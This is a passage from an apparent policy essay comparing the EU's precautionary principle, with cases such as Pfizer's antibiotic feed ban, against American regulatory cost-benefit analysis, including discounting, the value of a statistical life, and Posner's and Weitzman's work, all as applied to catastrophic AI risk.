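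Under the weak version of the principle, a company may release a new AI model unless the regulator can point to credible evidence of danger. Under the strong version, the company must keep the model back until it has shown that the model will not help anyone kill a million people, and it is hard to imagine what evidence could show that.

In EU law, the burden of proof depends on the product. Makers of medicines, pesticides and food additives must do the scientific work themselves and get approval before they can sell anything. For most other products, someone else has to show the danger first. The AI Act mostly takes the second approach to general-purpose models, since developers need no approval to release them. The compute threshold reverses the burden in one small respect, because the developer of a model above it must rebut the presumption that the model has high-impact capabilities.

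### The Commission's conditions

In 1999 the member states' governments asked for clear guidelines on precaution. The European Commission responded with its *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000). One of its aims was to stop countries from using precaution to disguise protectionism.

The Commission separated the decision whether to act from the decision how to act. Precaution applies only when scientists have identified a possible harmful effect and evaluated it as completely as they can, but the risk remains too uncertain to determine. The Commission added that the lack of a "quantitative evaluation of the probability" should not justify inaction. Regulators should also take account of a minority view among scientists if the minority is credible and has a recognised reputation.

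Whether to act is then a political decision about how much risk society will accept. Doing nothing can be a proper answer, and so can paying for research or warning the public. If the authorities do take measures, these should be:

- proportionate to the chosen level of protection, without aiming at zero risk;
- non-discriminatory, so that comparable situations receive the same treatment;
- consistent with earlier measures in similar fields where the data were complete;
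- preceded by an examination of the benefits and costs of acting and of not acting;
- open to review as the science advances;
- capable of assigning responsibility for producing the missing evidence.

The examination of benefits and costs includes an economic analysis where appropriate and feasible, but it also covers matters such as whether the public will accept the measure, and health carries more weight than money. A ban can be proportionate, and the Commission thought it might sometimes be the only possible response. Measures are provisional because they depend on what scientists find out, but review has no fixed deadline, so a measure can last for decades if scientists find out little.

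### Pfizer and the antibiotics in animal feed

The leading case shows how much evidence these conditions require. For years farmers had added small doses of antibiotics to animal feed to make the animals grow faster. Since the 1970s many scientists had warned that bacteria in the animals could become resistant and pass the resistance to humans, and that doctors would then lose drugs they needed. In December 1998 the Council, where member state governments legislate, banned four of these antibiotics as feed additives and left four others on the market.

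One of the banned antibiotics was virginiamycin, which only Pfizer produced. Denmark had already banned it, relying on a report from its national veterinary laboratory. The laboratory admitted that there was no acute threat to public health, because Danish doctors did not yet use streptogramins, the related human medicines, but it warned that this could change.

The Commission asked its Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition for an opinion. In July 1998 the committee replied that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark and that the Danish data did not justify a ban. It said a full risk assessment would have to wait for figures on how much resistance passed from farm animals to people. A few days later Denmark submitted an experiment on live rats as new evidence of such a transfer. The committee answered that the experiment contained nothing new. The Council imposed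 the ban anyway, as an interim measure.

Pfizer asked the Court of First Instance, now the General Court, to annul the ban. The company argued that the Council had sought "zero risk" and had acted on political rather than scientific grounds. On September 11, 2002, the court ruled against both Pfizer and Alpharma, which made another of the banned antibiotics.

Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, explains that the EU institutions did not have to prove that the risk was real or how serious it was, because the damage might happen before they could do so. But they could not rely on a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk", founded on "mere conjecture". According to the Court's press release, reprinted in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), there is a risk only if there is some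 probability that the harm will occur. Nobody can prove that a feed additive will never hurt anyone, so the lack of such proof was not enough for a ban.

The Court left the acceptable level of risk to the political institutions. It said the scientists on the committee had "neither democratic legitimacy nor political responsibilities", so the Council could reject their opinion. But the Council had to explain why, and its reasons had to be of at least the same scientific standard as the opinion.

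The Court was less strict about the rat experiment. It held that the committee's brief dismissal was not a scientific opinion, because the committee gave no reasons. The other body that had looked at the experiment consisted of representatives of the member states and was not independent. Only exceptional circumstances could excuse a ban without proper advice on such evidence. The Court found such circumstances because the institutions already had the committee's earlier opinion, the Danish data and Pfizer's own comments. This seems generous to the Council, since a regulator would have similar material in most cases of this kind.

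The judges refused to choose between the two sides on the science. Their review was as lenient as in *Fedesa*, and they found no manifest error. The Council's case was helped by the fact that resistance is virtually irreversible once it has spread. The institutions could therefore protect drugs that doctors hardly used yet but might need later.

*Pfizer* suggests that the EU courts could uphold a Commission restriction on an AI model even if it went against the advice of the Commission's scientific panel. The Commission would need to answer the panel's arguments in writing, with reasoning that other scientists could take seriously.

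### Costs and benefits inside proportionality

Pfizer also called the ban disproportionate. The judges divided this complaint into four questions in *Pfizer Animal Health / Consejo* (2002), the Spanish text of the Tribunal de Primera Instancia's judgment. The first three concerned the familiar issues of suitability, milder alternatives and excessive burdens. The fourth was whether a cost-benefit analysis showed the ban's disadvantages to be excessive compared with the advantages of doing nothing. In EU law, then, cost-benefit analysis is part of proportionality review.

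The best evidence on costs came from Sweden, which had stopped using antibiotics as feed additives in 1986. Swedish animals had serious health problems for about three years. Farmers then improved hygiene, total antibiotic use fell, and productivity recovered everywhere except in pig farming, where it stayed 2% lower. Pig farmers lost 74 million kronor in profits and poultry farmers 12 million.

Industry groups replied that Sweden had few animals and that a ban would cost far more in countries with intensive farming. They also argued that the ban could backfire, because more animals would fall ill and need antibiotic treatment. The Court accepted that Sweden's low density of animals partly explained its success. It thought any extra treatment would be partly offset by ending the constant low doses, which some experts considered more dangerous than short courses of high doses.

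Alpharma complained that nobody had done a cost-benefit analysis. The Court of First Instance answered that several reports before the institutions had assessed the economic effects. It would step in only if the institutions had made a manifest error in weighing those effects. It reasoned that public health came before economic considerations, that farmers could produce meat without these antibiotics, and that four others were still available. The Court did not ask how many lives the ban was likely to save or what each would cost.

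Regulators who invoke the precautionary principle must still assess the consequences of a restriction before imposing it. In 2018, the General Court of the European Union upheld EU limits on three insecticides that endanger bees but annulled the limits on a fourth, fipronil, because the Commission had imposed them without first assessing their impact (*The General Court confirms the validity of the restrictions*, 2018). A company challenging a restriction on its AI model would do well to ask for the impact assessment before disputing the science.

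### How consistently the EU applies precaution

Garnett and Parsons tested whether EU institutions followed the Commission's guidance. They searched the EU's legal database for the phrase "precautionary principle" and picked 15 cases for close reading: four directives, four regulations, three decisions by the Commission or Council, and four judgments of the Court of Justice. They rated each case by the severity of the harm, the evidence required and the kind of action taken.

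The eight laws applied precaution inconsistently. Three applied it strongly, including the directive on releasing genetically modified organisms, while three applied it moderately and two weakly. The seven decisions and judgments were more alike. Five applied it weakly, demanding firm evidence, and a sixth, on a Dutch limit on the wood preservative creosote, applied it weakly to moderately. The exception was the ban on exporting British beef during the BSE (mad cow disease) crisis. The evidence that BSE could kill people was incomplete when the Commission imposed the ban, but the Court accepted less evidence because the feared harm was so severe. Garnett and Parsons saw a general tendency to require less evidence where the threat to human health was severe.

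This tendency would help a regulator who fears an AI catastrophe, but the study is small. Garnett and Parsons chose cases that would illuminate the question, so their counts do not show how often EU bodies apply precaution strongly. They also considered only court cases between member states and the EU, which left out *Pfizer*. The research was funded by Syngenta, a pesticide maker that was then challenging the limits on bee-harming insecticides in court, although the paper states that its views are not Syngenta's.

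A simpler explanation for the pattern in the judgments may also be who imposed the rules. In all three judgments that they rated weak, a member state wanted stricter rules of its own, such as Denmark's on fruit juice with added vitamins. In the beef case, as in *Pfizer*, the EU itself had imposed the ban. Judges have good reason to be suspicious of national bans, because governments can use them to keep out foreign goods. If this explains the pattern, a government that banned an AI model on its own would need better evidence than the Commission would.

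### Attacking a rule as too weak

In the cases described so far, companies or governments complained of too much precaution. Others have used the principle to argue that the EU protected people too little. In 2007, for example, Sweden persuaded the Court of First Instance to annul the EU's approval of paraquat, a highly poisonous weedkiller.

Legal challenges to a whole law are harder to win. In *Blaise*, French activists on trial for damaging containers of weedkiller argued that the EU's pesticide regulation was not precautionary enough. *Fact or fiction* describes how the Court of Justice worked out what precaution required of the legislature, compared the regulation with that standard, and upheld the regulation.

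Challenges to individual approvals have been more successful. In 2021 the EU renewed its approval of the insecticide cypermethrin despite gaps in the file and areas of critical concern, and the campaign group Pesticide Action Network (PAN) Europe objected. PAN Europe's *EU highest Court declares toxic insecticide cypermethrin illegally re-approved* reports that judges annulled the Commission's refusal to reconsider. This is the winning side's account, and the group expects the approval to end as a result.

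An AI safety group would find it difficult to follow PAN Europe's route. PAN Europe used a review procedure that EU law reserves for environmental matters, and pesticides need an approval, which opponents can challenge. General-purpose AI models usually need no approval before release, so there is none to annul. A member state could still challenge a Commission decision that it considered too lenient.

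### The Code of Practice and international law

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice deals with precaution briefly, in the recitals to its safety and security chapter. Companies that sign it recognise that the precautionary principle has an important role, particularly where missing or poor data do not yet allow a complete assessment of a systemic risk. They therefore accept that they should consider where current trends in the adoption and development of models are leading when they identify systemic risks.

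The passage is a weak form of precaution because it neither requires a company to prove that its model is safe nor sets the point at which the company should stop. But it does commit developers to looking ahead, so they cannot ignore a danger just because today's model is not quite capable of it. The Council reasoned similarly about drugs that Danish doctors had not yet started to prescribe.

One legal argument, made in 2025, is that international law already obliges states to regulate extreme AI risk. The most natural basis for such a duty is the customary rule that a state must take reasonable care to prevent activities on its territory from seriously harming other countries. In 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea called precaution an integral part of that duty. This reasoning would seem to cover a model trained in one country that could help someone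 start a pandemic in another, even while the probability is unknown.

The precautionary principle's weak point is that it may not bind states that have not agreed to it. The European Commission claimed in 2000 that it had become a full-fledged principle of international law, but Garnett and Parsons note that lawyers still disagree about whether it is part of customary law. Most of the precedents also concern pollution and the sea. Even if the duty exists, it requires only reasonable care, and a government could argue that modest reporting rules meet that standard.

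### Majone's objection

The political scientist Giandomenico Majone published an influential criticism of the EU's approach in 2002. He objected that the Commission had drawn an artificial line between cases where scientists know enough for a normal risk assessment and cases where they do not. Knowledge comes in degrees, so regulators can place a case on whichever side they like. He also argued that precaution makes regulators focus on the worst case rather than the average of all possible losses, and that it discourages innovation.

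The first objection is correct about knowledge but weakens the law less than it seems to, because the Commission's conditions on proportionality, costs and review apply to every measure against risk, whether or not anyone invokes precaution. A regulator who misclassifies a case must still meet those conditions.

Garnett and Parsons report that defenders have also answered the charge about innovation by pointing out that the lost benefits are often hypothetical too. Defenders add that strict rules sometimes push companies to invent safer products. Hansen and Tickner studied 88 supposed false alarms, cases in which critics said regulators had acted for nothing, and concluded that all but four were either real risks or still undecided. This finding is limited because the undecided cases may still prove to be false alarms.

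Majone's point about averages is harder to answer when the feared harm is enormous. EU law requires regulators to consider costs, but *Alpharma* shows that they can do so without estimating an average loss.

### Does the EU trigger suit an AI catastrophe?

EU law requires scientific indications of danger but not a figure for its probability. This is an advantage with AI, because a regulator who faces one estimate of 1 in 10,000 and another of 1 in 10 million does not have to choose between them before acting. Whether the evidence on current models amounts to more than conjecture is disputed, but experts can at least investigate that question.

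The trigger probably works better for some AI dangers than for others. In *Pfizer*, scientists could study separate steps in the causal chain, such as whether resistance passed from one animal to another. Testers can similarly check whether a model gives a novice working instructions for a weapon. Loss of control is much harder to break into steps that anyone can observe in advance, so a regulator who feared it would be more open to the objection that her case was hypothetical.

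The Court's demands on regulators are also in tension, because it told them to decide which probability of harm is unacceptable and check whether the danger exceeds it, but let them act when nobody can state the probability. This mattered little for virginiamycin, because everyone could see that resistance was spreading and the argument was about how much animal feed contributed. With AI, a regulator could declare any credible chance of a million deaths unacceptable. That would cover both estimates, and only proportionality would limit what she could do.

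Review is a further difficulty. The Council could call its ban interim because researchers were already studying how resistance spreads. Experience will not settle the probability of an AI catastrophe in the same way. If the chance were 1 in 10,000 each year, the probability of getting through ten years without a disaster would be:

(1 − 1/10,000)^10 ≈ 99.9%

If the risk were 1 in 10 million a year, the chance of a decade without a catastrophe would be 99.9999%. The regulator would therefore learn almost nothing from such a decade about which risk estimate was right, and a provisional rule could become permanent by default. It would be better to tie the rule's review to something measurable, such as whether safeguards withstand determined attempts to break them.

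The antibiotics ban cost little money, only making some meat more expensive, and the rule that health comes before money was enough to justify it. If holding back an AI model delayed a treatment, lives would be at risk whether the regulator allowed the model or held it back, and the regulator could not use that rule to decide.

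## American regulatory cost-benefit analysis

Unlike the EU institutions in *Alpharma*, an American agency that wants to impose an expensive rule normally has to estimate how many lives the rule will save and at what cost, and submit its analysis to the White House.

President Ronald Reagan introduced the requirement for cost-benefit analysis in 1981 with Executive Order 12291. Bill Clinton replaced it in 1993 with Executive Order 12866, which still applies. Reagan's order required benefits to outweigh costs, while Clinton's requires only that they justify the costs, which leaves more room for benefits that nobody can price. Stuart Shapiro, who once reviewed rules at the White House, recounts in The Regulatory Review's *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2025) that opponents at first thought the method was biased against regulation. Opinion shifted as economists got better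 at measuring health and environmental benefits, because the analyses then began to favour stricter rules.

### How an agency does the analysis

The order covers "significant" rules and requires the fullest analysis only for those with an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more. Agencies follow the method in Circular A-4, issued by the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB).

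According to the Center for Effective Government, an agency starts by identifying the problem, including any failure of private markets or public institutions that calls for a new rule. It then forecasts what would happen without the rule, which is called the baseline. If most AI developers would test their models for weapons knowledge anyway, a rule requiring the tests costs less and achieves less than it appears to.

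Next, the agency compares alternatives, normally including one stricter and one milder than its preferred rule. Unlike a European court applying the necessity test, the analyst looks for the option with the greatest net benefit, even if it is more burdensome.

The analyst then puts a money value on as many effects as possible. This is easiest where there are good records, which nobody has for AI catastrophes. In 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration issued a rule requiring new cars to brake automatically when a crash is imminent. The agency could count past crashes and test how many the brakes would prevent, and it estimated that each year the rule would save at least 362 lives and cost about $354 million.

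Some effects, such as lost privacy, have no price. The analyst should count these in other units if possible and otherwise describe them, so that the decision-maker can consider them. For rules with an impact of more than $1 billion, the 2003 version of the circular also requires a formal analysis of probabilities, which OMB listed among that version's main changes.

The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), an office within OMB, reviews the draft rule and its analysis before publication and may send them back. The public then usually has 60 days to comment, according to *Executive Order 12866*, a summary by ACUS, a federal body that advises on administrative procedure. OIRA reviews the rule again before it becomes final.

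OIRA checks the economics but also works for the president. Shapiro writes that the president's preference almost always prevailed when an analysis contradicted it. Nobody can sue to enforce the executive order itself, although a court reviewing a rule may examine the analysis as part of the agency's reasons.

### The value of a statistical life

To compare deaths with dollars, analysts use the value of a statistical life, the dollar value assigned to preventing one expected death. They derive it mainly from the extra wages people accept for dangerous work. Suppose 10,000 workers each take an extra $1,370 a year for a job that adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of being killed that year. Together they receive $13.7 million, and on average the added risk kills one of them. The value of a statistical life is then $13.7 million, the figure the Department of Transportation uses for analyses in 2024 dollars.

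At that price, the 362 lives saved each year by automatic braking are worth almost $5 billion, about 14 times the cost of the rule. The same arithmetic works for an AI model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a million deaths:

100 expected deaths × $13.7 million = $1.37 billion

If the chance is 1 in 10 million, the expected loss is $1.37 million. A $100 million rule that removed the danger would pass easily on the first estimate and fail badly on the second.

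The price of $13.7 million per death may not be suitable for disasters. It is based on people who face small, separate risks, and a worker's pay is weak evidence of what a society would give up to avoid losing a million people at once. At that price, a million deaths come to $13.7 trillion, a little under half of what the American economy produces in a year. This total leaves out the further harm if so many deaths caused hospitals or governments to collapse.

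### Discounting a distant loss

Analysts reduce the value of future gains and losses, partly because money invested today can grow. The formula for a loss *L* that happens in *t* years, at a yearly discount rate *r*, is:

present value = *L* / (1 + *r*)^*t*

Over a century, the choice of rate matters enormously.

| Discount rate | Divide a loss 100 years away by | A $1 trillion loss becomes |
|---|---|---|
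| 2% | 7 | $138 billion |
| 3% | 19 | $52 billion |
| 7% | 868 | $1.2 billion |

If the trillion-dollar loss has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, its expected present value at a 7% discount rate is about $115,000. *Catastrophic Risk Review* (Livermore 2022) gives a more extreme example, in which a trillion-dollar harm 500 years from now is worth a little over $25 today at a 5% rate.

Critics of discounting object that a death in 100 years is as bad as a death now. Defenders answer that the government could invest the money and save more people later, but this is convincing only if somebody actually invests it and spends it on those people.

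Discounting matters much less for AI than for climate change if the feared disaster is close. A loss five years away is divided by about 1.1 at a 2% discount rate and by 1.4 at 7%. That difference is minor when estimates of the disaster's probability differ a thousandfold. The discount rate becomes important if the analysis also counts the future generations who would never be born.

### Break-even analysis

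When an agency cannot estimate a benefit, it can work out how large the benefit would have to be to cover the rule's cost. Cass Sunstein, who headed OIRA under President Obama, gives the example of a rule that costs $100 million and has benefits between $150 million and $5 billion. Even the lowest figure exceeds the cost, so the agency can go ahead.

The analyst can solve for a probability in the same way. For a $100 million rule meant to prevent a million deaths, the required cut in risk is:

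$100 million / (1,000,000 × $13.7 million) ≈ 1 in 137,000

The rule is worth adopting if it would eliminate a risk of at least 1 in 137,000. If it would remove only a tenth of the risk, the original risk must be at least 1 in 13,700.

Break-even analysis is helpful because "is the risk above 1 in 137,000?" is easier to discuss than "what is the risk?" But estimates of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 million fall on opposite sides of that threshold, so the analysis shows what the experts need to argue about without resolving the argument. It works best when all the credible estimates are on the same side.

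### Which Circular A-4 is in force

OMB issued Circular A-4 on September 17, 2003. It replaced that version in 2023, announcing the change in the Federal Register (OMB 2023), but the 2003 version is now back in force.

The 2023 revision applied to new proposals from March 1, 2024, and to most remaining final rules from January 1, 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. On January 31, 2025, President Trump ordered OMB to revoke the revision and reinstate the earlier text (Federal Register, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, 2025). OMB did so in February.

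The two versions use different discount rates, which could change the result for a catastrophic risk. The 2003 text tells agencies to use rates of 3% and 7%, although it allows an extra calculation at a lower rate when a rule affects future generations. The revision dropped the 7% rate. Its rate started at 2% and fell gradually to 1.1% for effects about 140 years away, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell.

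The two versions also differ on whose lives count. The 2003 text directs agencies to focus on people in the United States and report effects abroad separately, while the revision made it easier to include foreigners in the main total. Suppose the million deaths from an AI catastrophe were spread evenly across the world. About 4% of the victims would be American, so the 100 expected deaths would fall to four, worth $55 million. The $100 million rule would then pass only if foreign deaths were included. For an AI catastrophe in the near future, this choice matters far more than the discount rate.

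Trump's 2025 order also pressures agencies to ignore benefits. For each new regulation, an agency must identify at least ten old ones for repeal, and the total cost of new rules in the 2025 fiscal year had to be well below zero. A rule that prevented a pandemic would count as much against this cap as a useless rule with the same cost. But the order exempts rules that concern national security, so an AI rule about weapons might escape the cap.

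In October 2025 a memo from OIRA's acting head cut the time for reviewing deregulation from 90 days to 28, and to 14 for repeals of rules the administration considers unlawful. The memo lists benefits of deregulation that agencies need not quantify, such as greater private freedom. Shapiro objects that earlier presidents often overrode the economic analysis but at least tried to respect the norm that analysis leads to better rules. He concludes that serious cost-benefit analysis may survive only outside the executive branch.

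In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of an air pollution rule because it thought the figures suggested more certainty than was warranted. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) notes that this does not change the Clean Air Act, in which Congress told the EPA to set standards without weighing industry's costs against monetised health benefits. But if other agencies also left out benefits because they were uncertain, their analysis of a rule to prevent AI catastrophe would count its costs and none of its benefits.

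The Department of Transportation kept more of the traditional method. Its April 2026 rule requires officials either to do a cost-benefit analysis or to explain why the likely impact or the safety need makes one unnecessary (The National Law Review, *DOT Issues Final Rule to Reinstate and Expand Agency Enforcement*, 2026). They may also adopt a regulation whose measured costs exceed its benefits if they can justify it.

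### Why catastrophes rarely reach the analyst

Phillips-Robins wants to amend Circular A-4 to deal better with catastrophe. Livermore thinks the circular's wording is a secondary problem, because the analysis usually starts only after an agency has decided to regulate. If no agency proposes a rule on runaway AI, nobody calculates the cost of not having one.

This arrangement would make sense if agencies always regulated as much as they could, because OIRA would then only have to stop bad rules. Some economists have made roughly that assumption, including William Niskanen, who argued that agency heads seek ever larger budgets and powers. Livermore answers that officials don't earn more when their budgets grow, and that many would rather avoid controversy. The law also makes it easier to do nothing, because an agency that issues a rule must collect data, consult the public and defend itself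 in court, and it can avoid nearly all of this by not regulating.

Livermore gives three reasons why agencies are particularly likely to neglect catastrophes. The first is legal, since Congress often hasn't made anyone responsible for them. Many agencies shared authority over the Covid-19 pandemic, and when he wrote, no agency had taken the lead on advanced AI as the EPA had on pollution.

The second reason is political. Most of the people at risk live abroad or have not been born, so they cannot vote. The risk also builds up over periods much longer than an election cycle. An asteroid strike with a yearly chance of one in a million has a 1 in 100,000 chance over a decade, but about a 5% chance over 50,000 years.

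The third is psychological. People tend to ignore probabilities below some threshold, and they avoid thinking about disasters that make them feel helpless. Livermore admits that psychology can also have the opposite effect, because people overestimate dangers that are vivid or that they dread.

Livermore proposes a government-wide Catastrophic Risk Review, led by OIRA. Agencies would list the catastrophic risks within their powers, the public would comment, and a working group would recommend rules, research or new laws that pass a cost-benefit test. OIRA has taken the initiative before. Under George W. Bush, it sent agencies about a dozen public letters urging them to act, one of which helped bring about trans fat labels on food. Under Obama, it had agencies re-examine their old rules, and they found several hundred possible changes that were expected to save billions of dollars. Livermore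 concedes that the time might have been better spent on other work, and that OIRA would need more staff for the new review.

Kolt puts more of the blame on conventional risk analysis itself, which he argues encourages policymakers to dismiss dangers that seem improbable or are hard to quantify. In his view, AI companies won't correct this mistake themselves, because they are racing each other and would not pay for most of the harm they caused to society. He also cites a finding that only about 2% of papers at the leading AI conference concerned safety. He proposes that cost-benefit analysis of AI rules give extra weight to the worst outcomes.

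The two remedies could conflict. Livermore wants his review to maximise net benefits and warns that a precautionary standard might seem outside OIRA's role. Kolt's extra weight would depart from the usual calculation of expected deaths. Both wrote before AI catastrophe became a regular political subject, so lack of attention is a weaker explanation now than in 2022. The attention since then hasn't produced much analysis, however.

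### Filtered vents after Fukushima

Nuclear power is a useful test of Livermore's thesis because the United States has had a dedicated agency for it, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), since the 1970s. The NRC has clear authority, expert staff and decades of experience in estimating the chance of a meltdown.

During the 2011 Fukushima accident, operators struggled to release steam and gas from the damaged reactors before the pressure broke the containment. Venting relieves the pressure but can also release radioactive material, most of which a filter on the vent catches. In November 2012, NRC staff recommended that the commission require filtered vents at 31 American reactors with containments similar to Fukushima's, at a cost of roughly $15 million each.

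The benefits the NRC staff could put in dollars were less than the cost of the filters. A meltdown was very unlikely, and the NRC still valued a unit of radiation exposure at $2,000, a figure from 1995 that it has since more than doubled. The staff recommended the filters anyway, because the estimates were uncertain and a filter would add a layer of protection if everything else failed. In 2013 the commission ordered the plants to install vents that would work during a severe accident, but asked for more study of filters. The staff then estimated that the remaining cancer risk to people living nearby was already well below the commission's safety goal, and in 2015 the commission decided not to require filters.

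A break-even calculation shows how much depended on the probability of a meltdown. Suppose a reactor has 25 years left to run and a 1 in 50,000 chance of a meltdown each year. The chance over its remaining life is about 1 in 2,000, so a $15 million filter pays for itself only if it would prevent at least $30 billion of harm in a meltdown. But five large power reactors had melted down worldwide in about 15,000 reactor-years of operation, a rate of about 1 in 3,000 a year. At that rate, the filter needs to prevent only $1.8 billion of harm. Japan's government estimated in 2016 that Fukushima would cost about $190 billion, although a filter would have prevented only part of that.

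The historical rate is a poor guide to any one American plant, because three of the five meltdowns came from the same tsunami and Chernobyl had a very different design. An AI regulator wouldn't have even an imperfect historical rate to argue about.

The case partly supports Livermore, because it took a foreign disaster to put filters on the NRC's agenda. Once they were on the agenda, the NRC examined the risk for years and still rejected the filters, largely because the measurable benefits were too small. A review like the one Livermore proposes would bring AI risk to analysts' attention, but they might reach a similar conclusion.

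### How AI measures have avoided the test

No American measure against catastrophic AI risk appears to have gone through a full cost-benefit analysis. The Commerce Department came fairly close in September 2024, when it proposed that companies training the largest models report on their safety tests and security. It estimated that the paperwork would take about 5,000 hours a year in total, but did not put a value on any disaster the reports might help prevent. The proposal rested on an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, and the department never finalized it.

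Other federal measures fall under exemptions. Executive Order 12866 does not cover rules about military or foreign affairs functions. Chip export controls are more complicated, because the order still covers rules on exporting non-defence goods, but Congress has separately exempted export controls from the usual duty to consult the public first. The Commerce Department used that exemption in January 2025, when it limited worldwide exports of advanced AI chips and the weights of some powerful models (the numbers that a model learns in training). Four months later, it announced that it would withdraw the rule.

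Such exemptions are reasonable because a public analysis could reveal secrets or give buyers time to stockpile chips. However, an AI rule is most likely to count as a national security matter when it concerns weapons or cyberattacks, the dangers most likely to kill many people. The exemptions may therefore remove the analysis where a mistake would do the most harm.

State legislatures need no exemption from cost-benefit analysis because they are not required to do it. California did not have to estimate how many deaths SB 53 would prevent, and neither did New York for its own frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. The same was true when Illinois addressed a more ordinary danger in 2025 by restricting the use of AI in therapy. California's legislative committees do estimate what a bill will cost the state government, but those estimates leave out most of the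 costs to companies and all the benefits to the public.

California requires more economic analysis from its regulators than from its legislators. State law requires an economic assessment of major regulations, so California's privacy agency had to estimate the costs and benefits of its rules on automated decisions. Those rules cover matters such as hiring and credit, for which data are easier to find than for events that cause mass death.

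On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord on advanced AI. The Associated Press reported that the companies agreed to police themselves by adopting internal controls, hiring outside auditors and setting up board committees on safety. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, and because it isn't a regulation, it doesn't require a cost-benefit analysis. It could still have substantial costs if the companies delay useful models to comply, and close to no benefits if they don't comply.

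### Europe and America compared

People often associate Europe with precaution and the United States with cost-benefit analysis. Jonathan Wiener and colleagues tested this in *The Reality of Precaution* (2011). They combined about a dozen case studies with a comparison of how strictly each side regulated 100 risks between 1970 and 2004. They drew these risks at random from a list of nearly 3,000.

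Wiener and colleagues found that Europe and the United States were about equally precautionary overall, with a slight shift towards greater European precaution over the period studied. The two differed much more on individual risks. Europe was stricter about genetically modified food and hormones in beef, while the United States was stricter about fine particles in the air and the spread of mad cow disease through donated blood. The researchers concluded that both sides are selective about which dangers they treat with precaution.

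The random sample is the main strength of this work, because hand-picked examples can support the stereotype, as beef hormones do, or refute it, as air pollution does. But the data end in 2004, and an average over 100 risks gives a minor hazard the same weight as a catastrophic one.

AI seems to fit the same selective pattern. The European Union has binding duties for the most capable models, while the US federal government relies on a voluntary accord. But the United States has restricted exports of advanced chips much more than the EU has, based on a danger whose probability it never published.

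## Cost-benefit analysis adapted to catastrophe

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis works badly for AI catastrophes, but some economists and lawyers think the method should be repaired rather than abandoned. They developed most of their changes to it while studying particle accelerators and climate change, and have only recently turned to AI.

### Posner's price for extinction

Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, made the best-known early attempt to adapt cost-benefit analysis to catastrophe in his book *Catastrophe* (2004), which covered asteroid impacts, accelerator accidents, climate change and bioterrorism. According to Parson's review, *The Big One* (2007), Posner thought that all four deserved more attention and could be handled with one simple framework based on cost-benefit analysis.

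The accelerator was the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven in New York State. A few people feared that its collisions might create a "strangelet", a clump of exotic matter that would absorb ordinary matter until it had consumed the Earth. Published figures for the risk ranged from 1 in 500,000 over the machine's ten-year life to 1 in 500 million. The Harvard Crimson's *The End of the World As We Know It?* reports that Posner assumed, for the sake of argument, a chance of 1 in 10 million over the decade. With six billion people alive, that came to 600 expected deaths, or 60 a year.

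To put a price on them, Posner started from a survey of research on wages and safety products, which gave a median value of about $7 million for the statistical life of an American worker in his or her prime. Multiplying this by six billion people gives $42 quadrillion. But Posner thought this was too simple. As The Harvard Crimson explains, one of his reasons was that workers in poor countries may have to accept much greater risks for higher pay, so the same method gives their lives a much lower value. He settled on $600 trillion as a minimum, which works out at $100,000 for each person then alive. The expected loss from the accelerator is then:

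$600 trillion × 1/10,000,000 = $60 million over ten years

At a risk of 1 in 500,000 it would be $1.2 billion.

Posner's $600 trillion figure for human extinction is very low by his own standards. Reason magazine reported a talk in which he put the cost of a plague that killed 100 million Americans at $1 quadrillion, counting $7 million for each life and adding $300 trillion for pain and suffering. He therefore put a higher cost on a plague that spared most of humanity than on extinction. The two estimates are consistent only if the $600 trillion is a floor. A safety measure that is worth its cost at the floor is also worth it at any higher figure, but one that isn't worth its cost at the floor might still be justified.

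For the plague attack, Posner also worked backwards from spending to the risk that would justify it. The federal government was spending $2 billion a year on research to prevent such an attack, which would be the right amount if the research removed a yearly risk of 1 in 500,000. He thought the real risk was much higher, so the government was probably spending too little.

Mises Daily, a libertarian outlet, rejected this use of cost-benefit analysis altogether, calling the $600 trillion figure an unintentional *reductio ad absurdum* of economic analysis because some things have no dollar value. The Harvard physicist Gary Feldman objected more narrowly, telling The Harvard Crimson that the strangelet risk was so close to zero that this kind of analysis was no help.

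The physicist Adrian Kent had already identified a different problem with the figures in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003). They were upper limits, which physicists had inferred from the survival of the Moon and the stars under billions of years of bombardment by cosmic rays. A limit of 1 in 50 million means only that the evidence does not rule out a risk that large. Posner's $60 million is therefore better read as a loss the evidence could not rule out than as the expected loss.

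Kent also criticized the physicists. One group called an upper limit of 1 in 50 million on the probability of catastrophe "safe and stringent", although it allowed up to 120 expected deaths. Another group's most cautious limit allowed up to 60,000. An early draft by the second group said a limit of about 1 in 10,000 left a comfortable margin of error, but the group withdrew the remark after Kent objected. Multiplying the probability by the number of deaths was enough to show the mistake, without assigning a monetary value to a life.

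### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Posner assumed one probability and one loss. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman asked what happens when analysts are unsure how bad the outcomes could be. What he called the dismal theorem, published in 2009, shows that under certain assumptions the expected loss has no limit, so cost-benefit analysis gives no usable answer. The argument has four steps.

It starts with risk aversion. A dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one, so each further fall in consumption hurts more than the last. Economists often express this with a formula such as:

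welfare = −1 / consumption

If today's consumption is 1, welfare is −1. If consumption falls to a tenth of today's level, welfare falls to −10, a loss of 9. If it falls to a hundredth, the loss is 99.

The analyst also doesn't know the spread of possible outcomes, and even modest doubt about it can make a disaster far more likely. Suppose outcomes follow a bell curve and a disaster lies six standard deviations from the average, which gives it a probability of about 1 in a billion. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the true spread is twice as wide, in which case the disaster is only three standard deviations away. Its overall probability rises to about 1 in 7,400, more than 100,000 times the original figure.

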